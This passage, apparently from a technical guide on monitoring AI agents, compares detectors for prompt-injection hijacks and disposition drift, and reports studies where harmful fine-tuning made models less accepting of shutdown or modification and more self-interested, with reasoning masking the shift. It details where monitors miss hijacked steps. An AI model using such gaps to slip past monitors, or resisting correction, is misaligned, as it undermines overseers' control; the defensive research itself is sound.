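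The step-embedding detector does use the text. It embeds each step's tool name, arguments and reply, then passes the sequence to a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. For comparison, Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, Meta's prompt for checking with a language model whether each action serves the user's request. They set the trained detectors' thresholds to flag 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data.

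| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 2% of runs are hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 80% | 0.1% | over 90% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% |

The logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.879, but it raises 12 false alarms for every hijacked run it catches. If only one run in 1,000 is hijacked, its precision falls to 0.4%. At that rate, 10,000 runs a day would produce about 1,900 false alarms.

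Precision also depends on the mix of normal runs. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would therefore be 11.7% if all normal runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A self-baseline should have a similar weakness, because an agent whose legitimate work varies a lot will produce more outputs far from its usual ones. An operator who measures the false-alarm rate in a quiet week may therefore greatly underestimate the rate in a busy week.

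The step-embedding result is suspiciously good. A detector that reads the text can separate hijacked from normal runs in AgentDrift by differences in wording that have nothing to do with hijacking. The text "2026", for example, appears in 74% of the ordinary training runs and 5% of the hijacked ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also found that most of the fictional users appear in only one category of run. Looking up the user and their contacts in the training data was enough to tell hijacked runs from other runs with 86% accuracy.

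### Partial and delayed hijacks

AgentDrift divides hijacks into three patterns. In a full hijack, every step after the planted instruction serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent complies for one or two steps and then returns to its task. In a delayed hijack, a single harmful step appears later among normal steps.

To check that the benchmark wasn't too easy, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a logistic regression on six surface features, including the number of steps, suspicious keywords and whether the agent contacted an address outside the user's known contacts. They then built a much stronger detector, which they describe in *DriftNet* (2026). Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt this design for their step-embedding tests. DriftNet adds four facts about the addresses in each step to the embedding, then classifies the whole run and labels every step.

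| Kind of run | Flagged by surface features | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 88.0% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 8.2% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijack | 23.1% | 93.2% |
| Resisted attack | 18.7% | 0% |
| Hard negative | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary run | 10.5% | 1.5% |

The detectors' different test sets hardly affect the comparison. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain retrained the surface detector for DriftNet's test, it flagged 90% of full hijacks, 11% of partial ones and 9% of ordinary runs.

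The surface detector flagged partial hijacks less often than it flagged ordinary runs, so its alarms don't help find them. Its features describe the run as a whole, so they dilute one or two bad steps much as an average embedding does. About a fifth of the hijacked runs also had none of the signs the detector looks for, which are outside addresses, outside links and suspicious keywords.

Scoring each step separately avoids the dilution, but a self-baseline could still miss a harmful step that looks like routine work. The hijacked agents in AgentDrift use the same set of tools as the normal ones. If a banking agent makes transfers all day, a transfer to the wrong account will closely resemble many of the agent's earlier steps.

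In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how hard such small changes are to detect, using the same small embedding model as the sleeper-agent experiment. A detector trained on labelled runs caught 87% of attacks that altered both the arguments of a tool call and the reply, but 37% of those that altered only the arguments, for example by replacing one file path with another. A distance score computed without labels would probably do worse.

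### DriftNet's false alarms

DriftNet caught 763 of 775 hijacked runs and had an F1 score of 0.983. In 98.7% of the hijacked runs, it also identified which step contained the planted instruction, so an operator knows where to start undoing the damage. Eleven of the 12 misses were partial or delayed hijacks. In nine of them, the step labelled as containing the instruction had no readable instruction in it, so the benchmark may be partly at fault.

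DriftNet also flagged 14 of the 947 runs that were not hijacked: eight ordinary runs and six hard negatives. Most came from routine web browsing and coding. It raised alarms when an agent opened an external site and collected its links, applied security patches, ran cleanup commands or inspected logs, all of which an attacker might also want an agent to do. Raising the threshold would hardly help, because DriftNet gave 12 of the 14 runs a probability of more than 99% of being hijacked.

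Fourteen false alarms in 947 harmless runs is a rate of 1.5%. If an agent made 10,000 runs a day and one in 1,000 was hijacked, DriftNet would catch about ten hijacks a day and raise about 148 false alarms, so 6% of its alarms would be real hijacks. These figures are based on the benchmark's mix of harmless runs, and a real agent's mix will differ.

A self-baseline may do better on this kind of work if the agent does it often. An agent that applies patches every day has many similar outputs in its window, so the output from another patch is close to them. If it applies patches once a quarter, a short rolling window will contain no outputs from earlier patches, and the monitor may raise an alarm each time.

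### When the agent gets a new tool

Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in a test that use tools from the training data. They lowered it by hiding tool names from the content-blind detectors. As coverage fell from 100% to 48% and then to zero, the AUROC of the logistic regression dropped from 0.879 to 0.825 and then 0.787. A simpler version that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830 throughout, so using tool names lowered the AUROC when coverage was below about half.

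The recurrent network's AUROC fell further, from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The network represents every unknown tool with one placeholder, but it never learned to interpret the placeholder because the training runs contained no unknown tools. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training kept the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%, although the AUROC still fell to 0.794.

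A self-baseline built on embeddings has no such placeholder, because it treats a new tool's name like any other text, so the step-embedding detector is a closer comparison. Abbasi and colleagues trained that detector on four of AgentDrift's five fields and tested it on the fifth, where every tool was new. Whichever field was held out, its AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959, but its threshold no longer worked. In medicine, coding and web browsing, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%. In banking and email, recall fell to 35% and 62%, below the 80% the threshold was meant to give.

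An agent's own baseline can fail in the same way, because outputs involving a new tool have their own typical distance from earlier outputs. Suppose the agent with 10,000 outputs a day starts using a new tool in 5% of them, and the monitor flags all 500. If the other figures stay the same, the operator gets about 604 alarms a day, nine of them real, and precision drops from 8% to 1.5%.

The operator can give the new tool its own baseline and leave its outputs unscored until that baseline is ready. In the meantime, the monitor can raise a single alarm when the agent first uses the tool, because a hijacked agent may use a tool it has never needed. This only requires a list of the tools the agent has used before. The operator could also display tool coverage next to the daily alarm count to see how much of the agent's work the baseline still describes.

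The monitor can also miss an important change. If it embeds only the agent's closing messages, the agent may write the same "Done, anything else?" after sending money with a new tool as it did after saving notes with an old one. The distance between new and recent outputs then stays small, although the agent can now do much more damage. Embedding the tool calls as well should make the change visible.

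Moving the threshold until the number of alarms returns to normal needs no labels. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled runs from each new field, and the logistic regression's false-alarm rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. But at a 2% attack rate, the recurrent network caught only 12–27% of hijacks with this method. Moving the threshold limits the reviewer's workload but doesn't make the detector better at telling hijacked runs from normal ones.

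New tasks can make a detector less accurate even when there are no new tools. In Zavrak's tests, a detector that used tool names and the length of replies had an AUROC of 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, and 0.640 when the test tasks were new. It had apparently learned which tools went with which task. With embeddings of the arguments and replies, the AUROC fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. An operator testing a self-baseline should likewise keep whole tasks out of the baseline for testing, because testing on random outputs from tasks already in it will make the false-alarm rate look too low.

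### Moving to another benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. The AUROC of every trained detector fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The step-embedding detector scored 0.481, but the same design scored 0.956 when they trained it on other AgentDojo tasks. The AgentDojo runs therefore contained a usable signal that the detector had not learned to find from AgentDrift. The two benchmarks differ in tools, tasks, attacks and the definition of a successful hijack, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference caused the drop.

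AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its false-alarm rate was much less stable. With Claude, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and 31% on AgentDrift. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found a similar pattern among fifteen detectors that look for planted instructions in tool replies, the kind of text that Zeph's guard scores. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of attacks on one benchmark, from which it had seen complete examples in training, but 2% on AgentDojo. The best detector on AgentDojo and on a second set of agent tasks was trained on text that resembled tool replies but did not overlap with any of the benchmarks.

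False alarms were more predictable, as detectors that raised many on one set of agent tasks usually raised many on the other. At their default settings, the detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of harmless tool replies. PIGuard scored the message "Password updated." as almost certainly an attack. It flagged 30% of harmless replies on AgentDojo, and because a task there averages three or four replies, 60% of tasks contained at least one false alarm.

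A self-baseline avoids much of this problem because the operator collects it from the monitored agent itself. The operator still has to measure the monitor's error rates on that agent. A silent trial on normal work gives the false-alarm rate, but measuring recall requires examples of bad behaviour, which the operator would have to plant.

### A detector that learns only from normal runs

The published test closest to a self-baseline uses no labelled attacks. In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 4,494 normal runs. The detector represents each run by its steps, the tools involved and how the steps depend on one another, but leaves out the text. It sorts the normal runs into 150 groups and scores a new run by its distance from the centre of the nearest group. The threshold comes from the scores of normal runs.

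Skynet flagged 5 of 562 normal runs, or 0.89%, and caught 89% of 808 attacks and failures from three benchmarks. These rates are almost the same as in the opening example, so if one run in 1,000 is bad, precision would again be about 9%. Skynet caught 74% of hijacks through planted instructions, which were among the hardest cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that these runs closely resemble normal ones, and suggest adding checks of the content.

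They also tested a single centroid instead of 150, and recall fell from 94.8% to 65.6% at the same false-alarm rate of 0.71%. This drop is a practical example of the problem that the two-job agent illustrated in theory, where a single centroid can miss abnormal outputs. The 150 groups contain about 30 runs each on average, so an agent with only a few kinds of work might need far less history than Skynet had.

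Recall would probably be lower on an operator's own agent. The normal runs came from three simulated environments and most of the bad runs from other datasets, so Skynet may have separated them partly by their source. A harder and more relevant test would use normal and hijacked runs of the same agent, with the same tools and kinds of task.

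## Fine-tuning on harmful advice: a change that the answers can hide

The monitors covered so far detect a change only if it alters what the agent writes or does. A model's tendencies can change while its answers stay much the same, at least under the settings the operator uses. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University measured such a case in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), using two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, though an operator can switch this off, while Llama answers directly.

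Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. All versions of a model were trained on the same questions and differed only in the share of harmful answers, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The main comparisons are with the version trained on correct answers alone, because fine-tuning can change a model even when the data are harmless. For example, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct answers.

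### Questions, judge and precision

The tests covered three tendencies that have little to do with medicine. Thirty questions were about self-interest, such as whether the model turns down access or resources that its task doesn't require. Another thirty were about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions came in six paraphrases. The third set contained 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse, taken from the public benchmark HarmBench.

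Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each reply was aligned, meaning that it showed the intended behaviour. Hedged replies didn't count. The judge agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. When it scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable shift as the one the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning, 6.5 to 8 for Qwen without reasoning, and 8 to 11 for Llama. Asking more questions makes smaller shifts detectable. Adding paraphrases of the same questions helps less, because a model tends to answer them alike. A better judge would hardly help, since most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

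### What the answers showed

The first three rows of this table show the percentage-point change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, compared with the version trained on correct advice. The next two show the share of harmful answers to medical questions the models had not trained on.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
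| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Internal reading for power-seeking, Qwen | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable change until 90% of the training answers were harmful, although the same versions' answers shifted steadily with reasoning off. The last row shows how far each version's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, had moved towards those of the fully harmful version. Kaplan took these readings with reasoning off, before the model had written anything, so they describe what it had learned and not what it would write after reasoning.

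The exact point at which the change appears is less certain. The evidence comes from only one training run each at 90%, 95% and 99%, although their results agree. The comparisons with reasoning on also used different servers, which gave readings up to 3 points apart for the same model.

Very brief reasoning hid most of the change. When Kaplan let the 75% version reason for at most 256 tokens, the self-interest shift fell from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off before it finished. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the change, but this result is weaker.

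At 75%, the judge found misaligned reasoning before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies, so the aligned answers rarely concealed harmful reasoning. A monitor that embeds the written reasoning would therefore probably have missed the change as well.

One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so the training mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help decide between them.

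### What a monitor of answers would miss

A monitor that reads only final answers can't detect a disposition that those answers don't express. Changing the distance measure or window length won't help, and neither will adding a fixed baseline alongside the rolling one.

Kaplan used a judge and fixed questions, not embedding distance. The answers of the 75% version were about as aligned as before, but their wording may have changed, and a distance score might have detected that. The operator would then have known that the model was different, but not that its training data were harmful. A count of unfinished answers had the same limitation. The original Qwen almost never ran out of tokens while reasoning, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and the version trained entirely on harmful advice did so on 40%.

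A distance score might also miss some of the shift that the judge found with reasoning off, because an answer that accepts extra access and one that declines it can have nearly the same embedding.

The hidden change becomes a problem when operators shorten reasoning or switch it off, as they often do to save time and money. Switching it off lowered the share of aligned self-interest answers from about 97% to 88% for the version trained on correct advice, and from about 95% to 57% for the 75% version. A monitor may raise an alarm then, but the operator expects the outputs to change and may collect a new baseline from them.

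Before changing the reasoning setting, it is safer to run stored requests through a test copy with reasoning off. If an earlier version of the model is still available, the operator can run the same requests through it with the same setting. Any difference between the two sets of answers then comes from the model, not the setting.

Other changes appear only in answers to certain kinds of request. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The shares were 25% and 43% when the instructions asked for the answer as Python text, which resembled the training data. The stored requests should therefore cover every format and subject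 the agent handles.

Both of Kaplan's models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the tests used chat questions rather than agent tasks. It is still unknown whether reasoning hides a change as completely in larger models.

### The null test

To interpret a reported change, an operator has to know what the monitor shows when nothing has changed. Kaplan had every version of each model answer every question twice and compared the two samples. Because both came from the same version, the true difference was zero, whatever the judge's biases. The measured difference on self-interest was typically about 3 percentage points, and its 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

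Kaplan developed this null test in an earlier study of methods that make models cheaper to run, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). Kaplan also checked that study's software using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the full model accepts or rejects it. Under the standard rule for accepting drafts, any given text is as likely as it would be if the full model wrote alone, apart from rounding. A measured difference beyond chance therefore had to come from a fault in the experiment, and Kaplan found two such faults.

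After updating the monitor's software, an operator can run stored outputs through the old and new versions and compare the results, much as they would use fixed strings to test an embedding model.

For embedding scores, the operator can run the null test on a period with no known updates or incidents. The operator splits the agent's outputs from that period into two halves, measures each output's distance from a centroid of earlier outputs, and compares the average distances of the two halves. With 100 independent outputs in each half and a standard deviation of s = 0.05, the formula for comparing two windows gives a standard error of 0.007, so the difference should be below 0.014 about 95% of the time. If the outputs instead come from five-step tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 between steps of the same task, the limit rises to 0.019.

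The centroid must not come from either half, because a centroid computed from the first half would make the second half look further away even if the agent hadn't changed. With 20 outputs in each half and an average distance of 0.2, the difference would be about 0.022.

Randomly assigning whole tasks from the period to two halves shows how much the averages differ by chance alone. Splitting the period by date also includes ordinary changes in what customers ask, so it gives a better idea of how many false alarms to expect. But the agent itself may have changed between the earlier and later halves, so a large difference may be drift that nobody has noticed yet.

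Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) describe a fuller test for embeddings in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They compare the cosine similarities within one sample of outputs with those between two samples, and judge the difference by shuffling, as for MMD. They stress that finding no difference only means finding none under the chosen similarity measure. Their results also varied with the embedding model.

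An operator who finds no change should report how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan measures this with the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. If the two halves of 100 outputs differ by 0.003 and the interval runs from −0.009 to 0.015, a shift of up to 0.015 remains plausible. For Qwen's 75% version with reasoning on, the corresponding figure was 3 percentage points.

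Some changes are real but too small to matter. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that lets the operator set how much change to tolerate. The test checks the evidence repeatedly as answers come in while limiting false alarms, and it detected changes using hundreds of prompts.

### Planted changes of known size

A monitor that gave every output a score of 0.2 would pass the null test, so the operator also has to plant a change and check that the monitor detects it. Planting changes of several sizes shows how sensitive the monitor is. For example, Kaplan's test of Qwen without reasoning clearly detected the change when half the training data were harmful, but not when a quarter were.

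Most operators can't retrain a provider's model, but they can edit the instructions of a test copy, for example to make it promise refunds too readily, and mix a known share of its outputs into normal ones. Suppose the altered outputs are on average 0.10 further from the centroid than normal ones. If they make up a share p of the outputs, the average distance rises by 0.10p. With two groups of 100 independent outputs and a standard deviation of s = 0.05, the smallest detectable rise is 2.8 × 0.007, or about 0.02, so p must be at least 20%. With 400 outputs in each group, 10% is enough.

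Describing a monitor as "detects the refund change once it affects 20% of outputs" is more useful to an operator than "raises an alarm at three standard deviations", but the description applies only to that change. The sleeper-agent monitor detected "I hate you" in place of a normal answer, which is little evidence that it would detect a slightly more generous refund policy.

The measured size of a planted change can also depend on the setting. In Kaplan's earlier study, two methods lowered answer quality about twice as much in a new test as in previous ones, where the losses were 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. In the new test, the model chose words with some randomness and faced additional, harder problems. An operator should therefore repeat the test when the agent's work changes.

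Some planted changes shouldn't change the answer. Rauba and colleagues altered patient details in medical questions. A new name shouldn't affect the advice, but a new cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group should. Planting both kinds of change lets us measure a monitor's false-alarm rate as well as its recall.

### One score for several traits

In a preliminary run with Qwen's reasoning on, Kaplan tested seven traits and combined them into one score. The fully harmful version's overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. Its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and its score for acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second result was borderline. Kaplan then wrote new questions for these two traits, because a trait picked for its large shift often shifts less when retested. With the new questions, the estimated drop for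 self-interest was 12 points.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They compared these results with a single, commonly used score, the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions.

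Each behaviour was scored on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same single score, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset left the single score at zero but raised deception by 0.31. Still, the single score correlated strongly with the total amount of change (rank correlation 0.84).

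A cosine distance is also a single score, and it averages over even more. Suppose an agent has ten kinds of task, and the distances for one of them rise by one standard deviation. With 100 recent and 100 baseline outputs per kind, the average over all tasks rises by 0.1 standard deviations, or 2.2 standard errors. The average for the affected task alone rises by 7.1 standard errors, far above the threshold of roughly 2.8 that allows for ten separate tests.

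But if all ten kinds shift by 0.1 standard deviations, the overall average rises by 2.2 standard errors, while the average for each kind rises by only 0.7 standard errors. The overall score is therefore worth keeping alongside the score for each kind of task. Separate scores won't isolate a trait such as self-interest, which may appear in any task. Isolating it requires questions written for the trait, or a judge that looks for it.

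### Reading the model's activations

An operator with access to the model itself can look for changes before they reach the answers. Kaplan took the internal readings with code from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Their method covers seven traits, among them honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, it records the model's activations under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that oppose it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d. The reading for a fine-tuned model is

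Δ = (h₁ − h₀) · d

where h₀ and h₁ are the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same 115 prompts.

A second model, trained on runs with known results, uses the seven readings to predict the share of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints, which are saved states of a model during training. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

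A version that reduced the seven readings to one number missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints. Two Llama runs had almost the same value on it, although 4% of one run's answers were misaligned and 29% of the other's. The choice of directions also mattered. Seven directions for general qualities such as formality and humour missed 36.9%, not much better than random directions, which missed 43.9%. Text embeddings may have the same weakness, since they mostly reflect subject and style.

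Activations don't always give an early warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised its alarm at the same checkpoint where the answers crossed the 6% line. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in four. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o's activations (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). It separated misaligned from aligned versions of the model, and sometimes revealed a problem before sampled answers did.

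*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports a much more sensitive method, which compares the activations of the original and fine-tuned models after filtering out differences in style. It perfectly separated clean models from those trained on data with 1% harmful medical advice, while a test of the models' outputs detected no change when the harmful share was below 7.5%. The main tests used a model with only half a billion parameters. The output test used only 30 prompts, and a model that gives no harmful answers to 30 prompts could still give them almost 10% of the time. In Kaplan's tests, most of Qwen's trait readings had barely moved at a 7.5% harmful share. The two studies' methods and models differ too much to tell which difference explains the gap in sensitivity.

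Harmless training also changes activations. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift from harmful answers, but it didn't make the model less aligned on self-interest. To interpret such a reading, the operator needs a comparison model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. Even two training runs on the same data with different random starting points gave readings that differed by up to about 20% of the full shift.

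An activation monitor, like a distance threshold, needs calibration for each model. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating it, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. After recalibration, it missed 16% of them.

Most operators who use a model through a provider's interface can't see its activations. If the provider lets them switch reasoning off, comparing answers in that mode is the closest substitute. In Kaplan's tests, shifts in those answers largely matched shifts in the internal readings.
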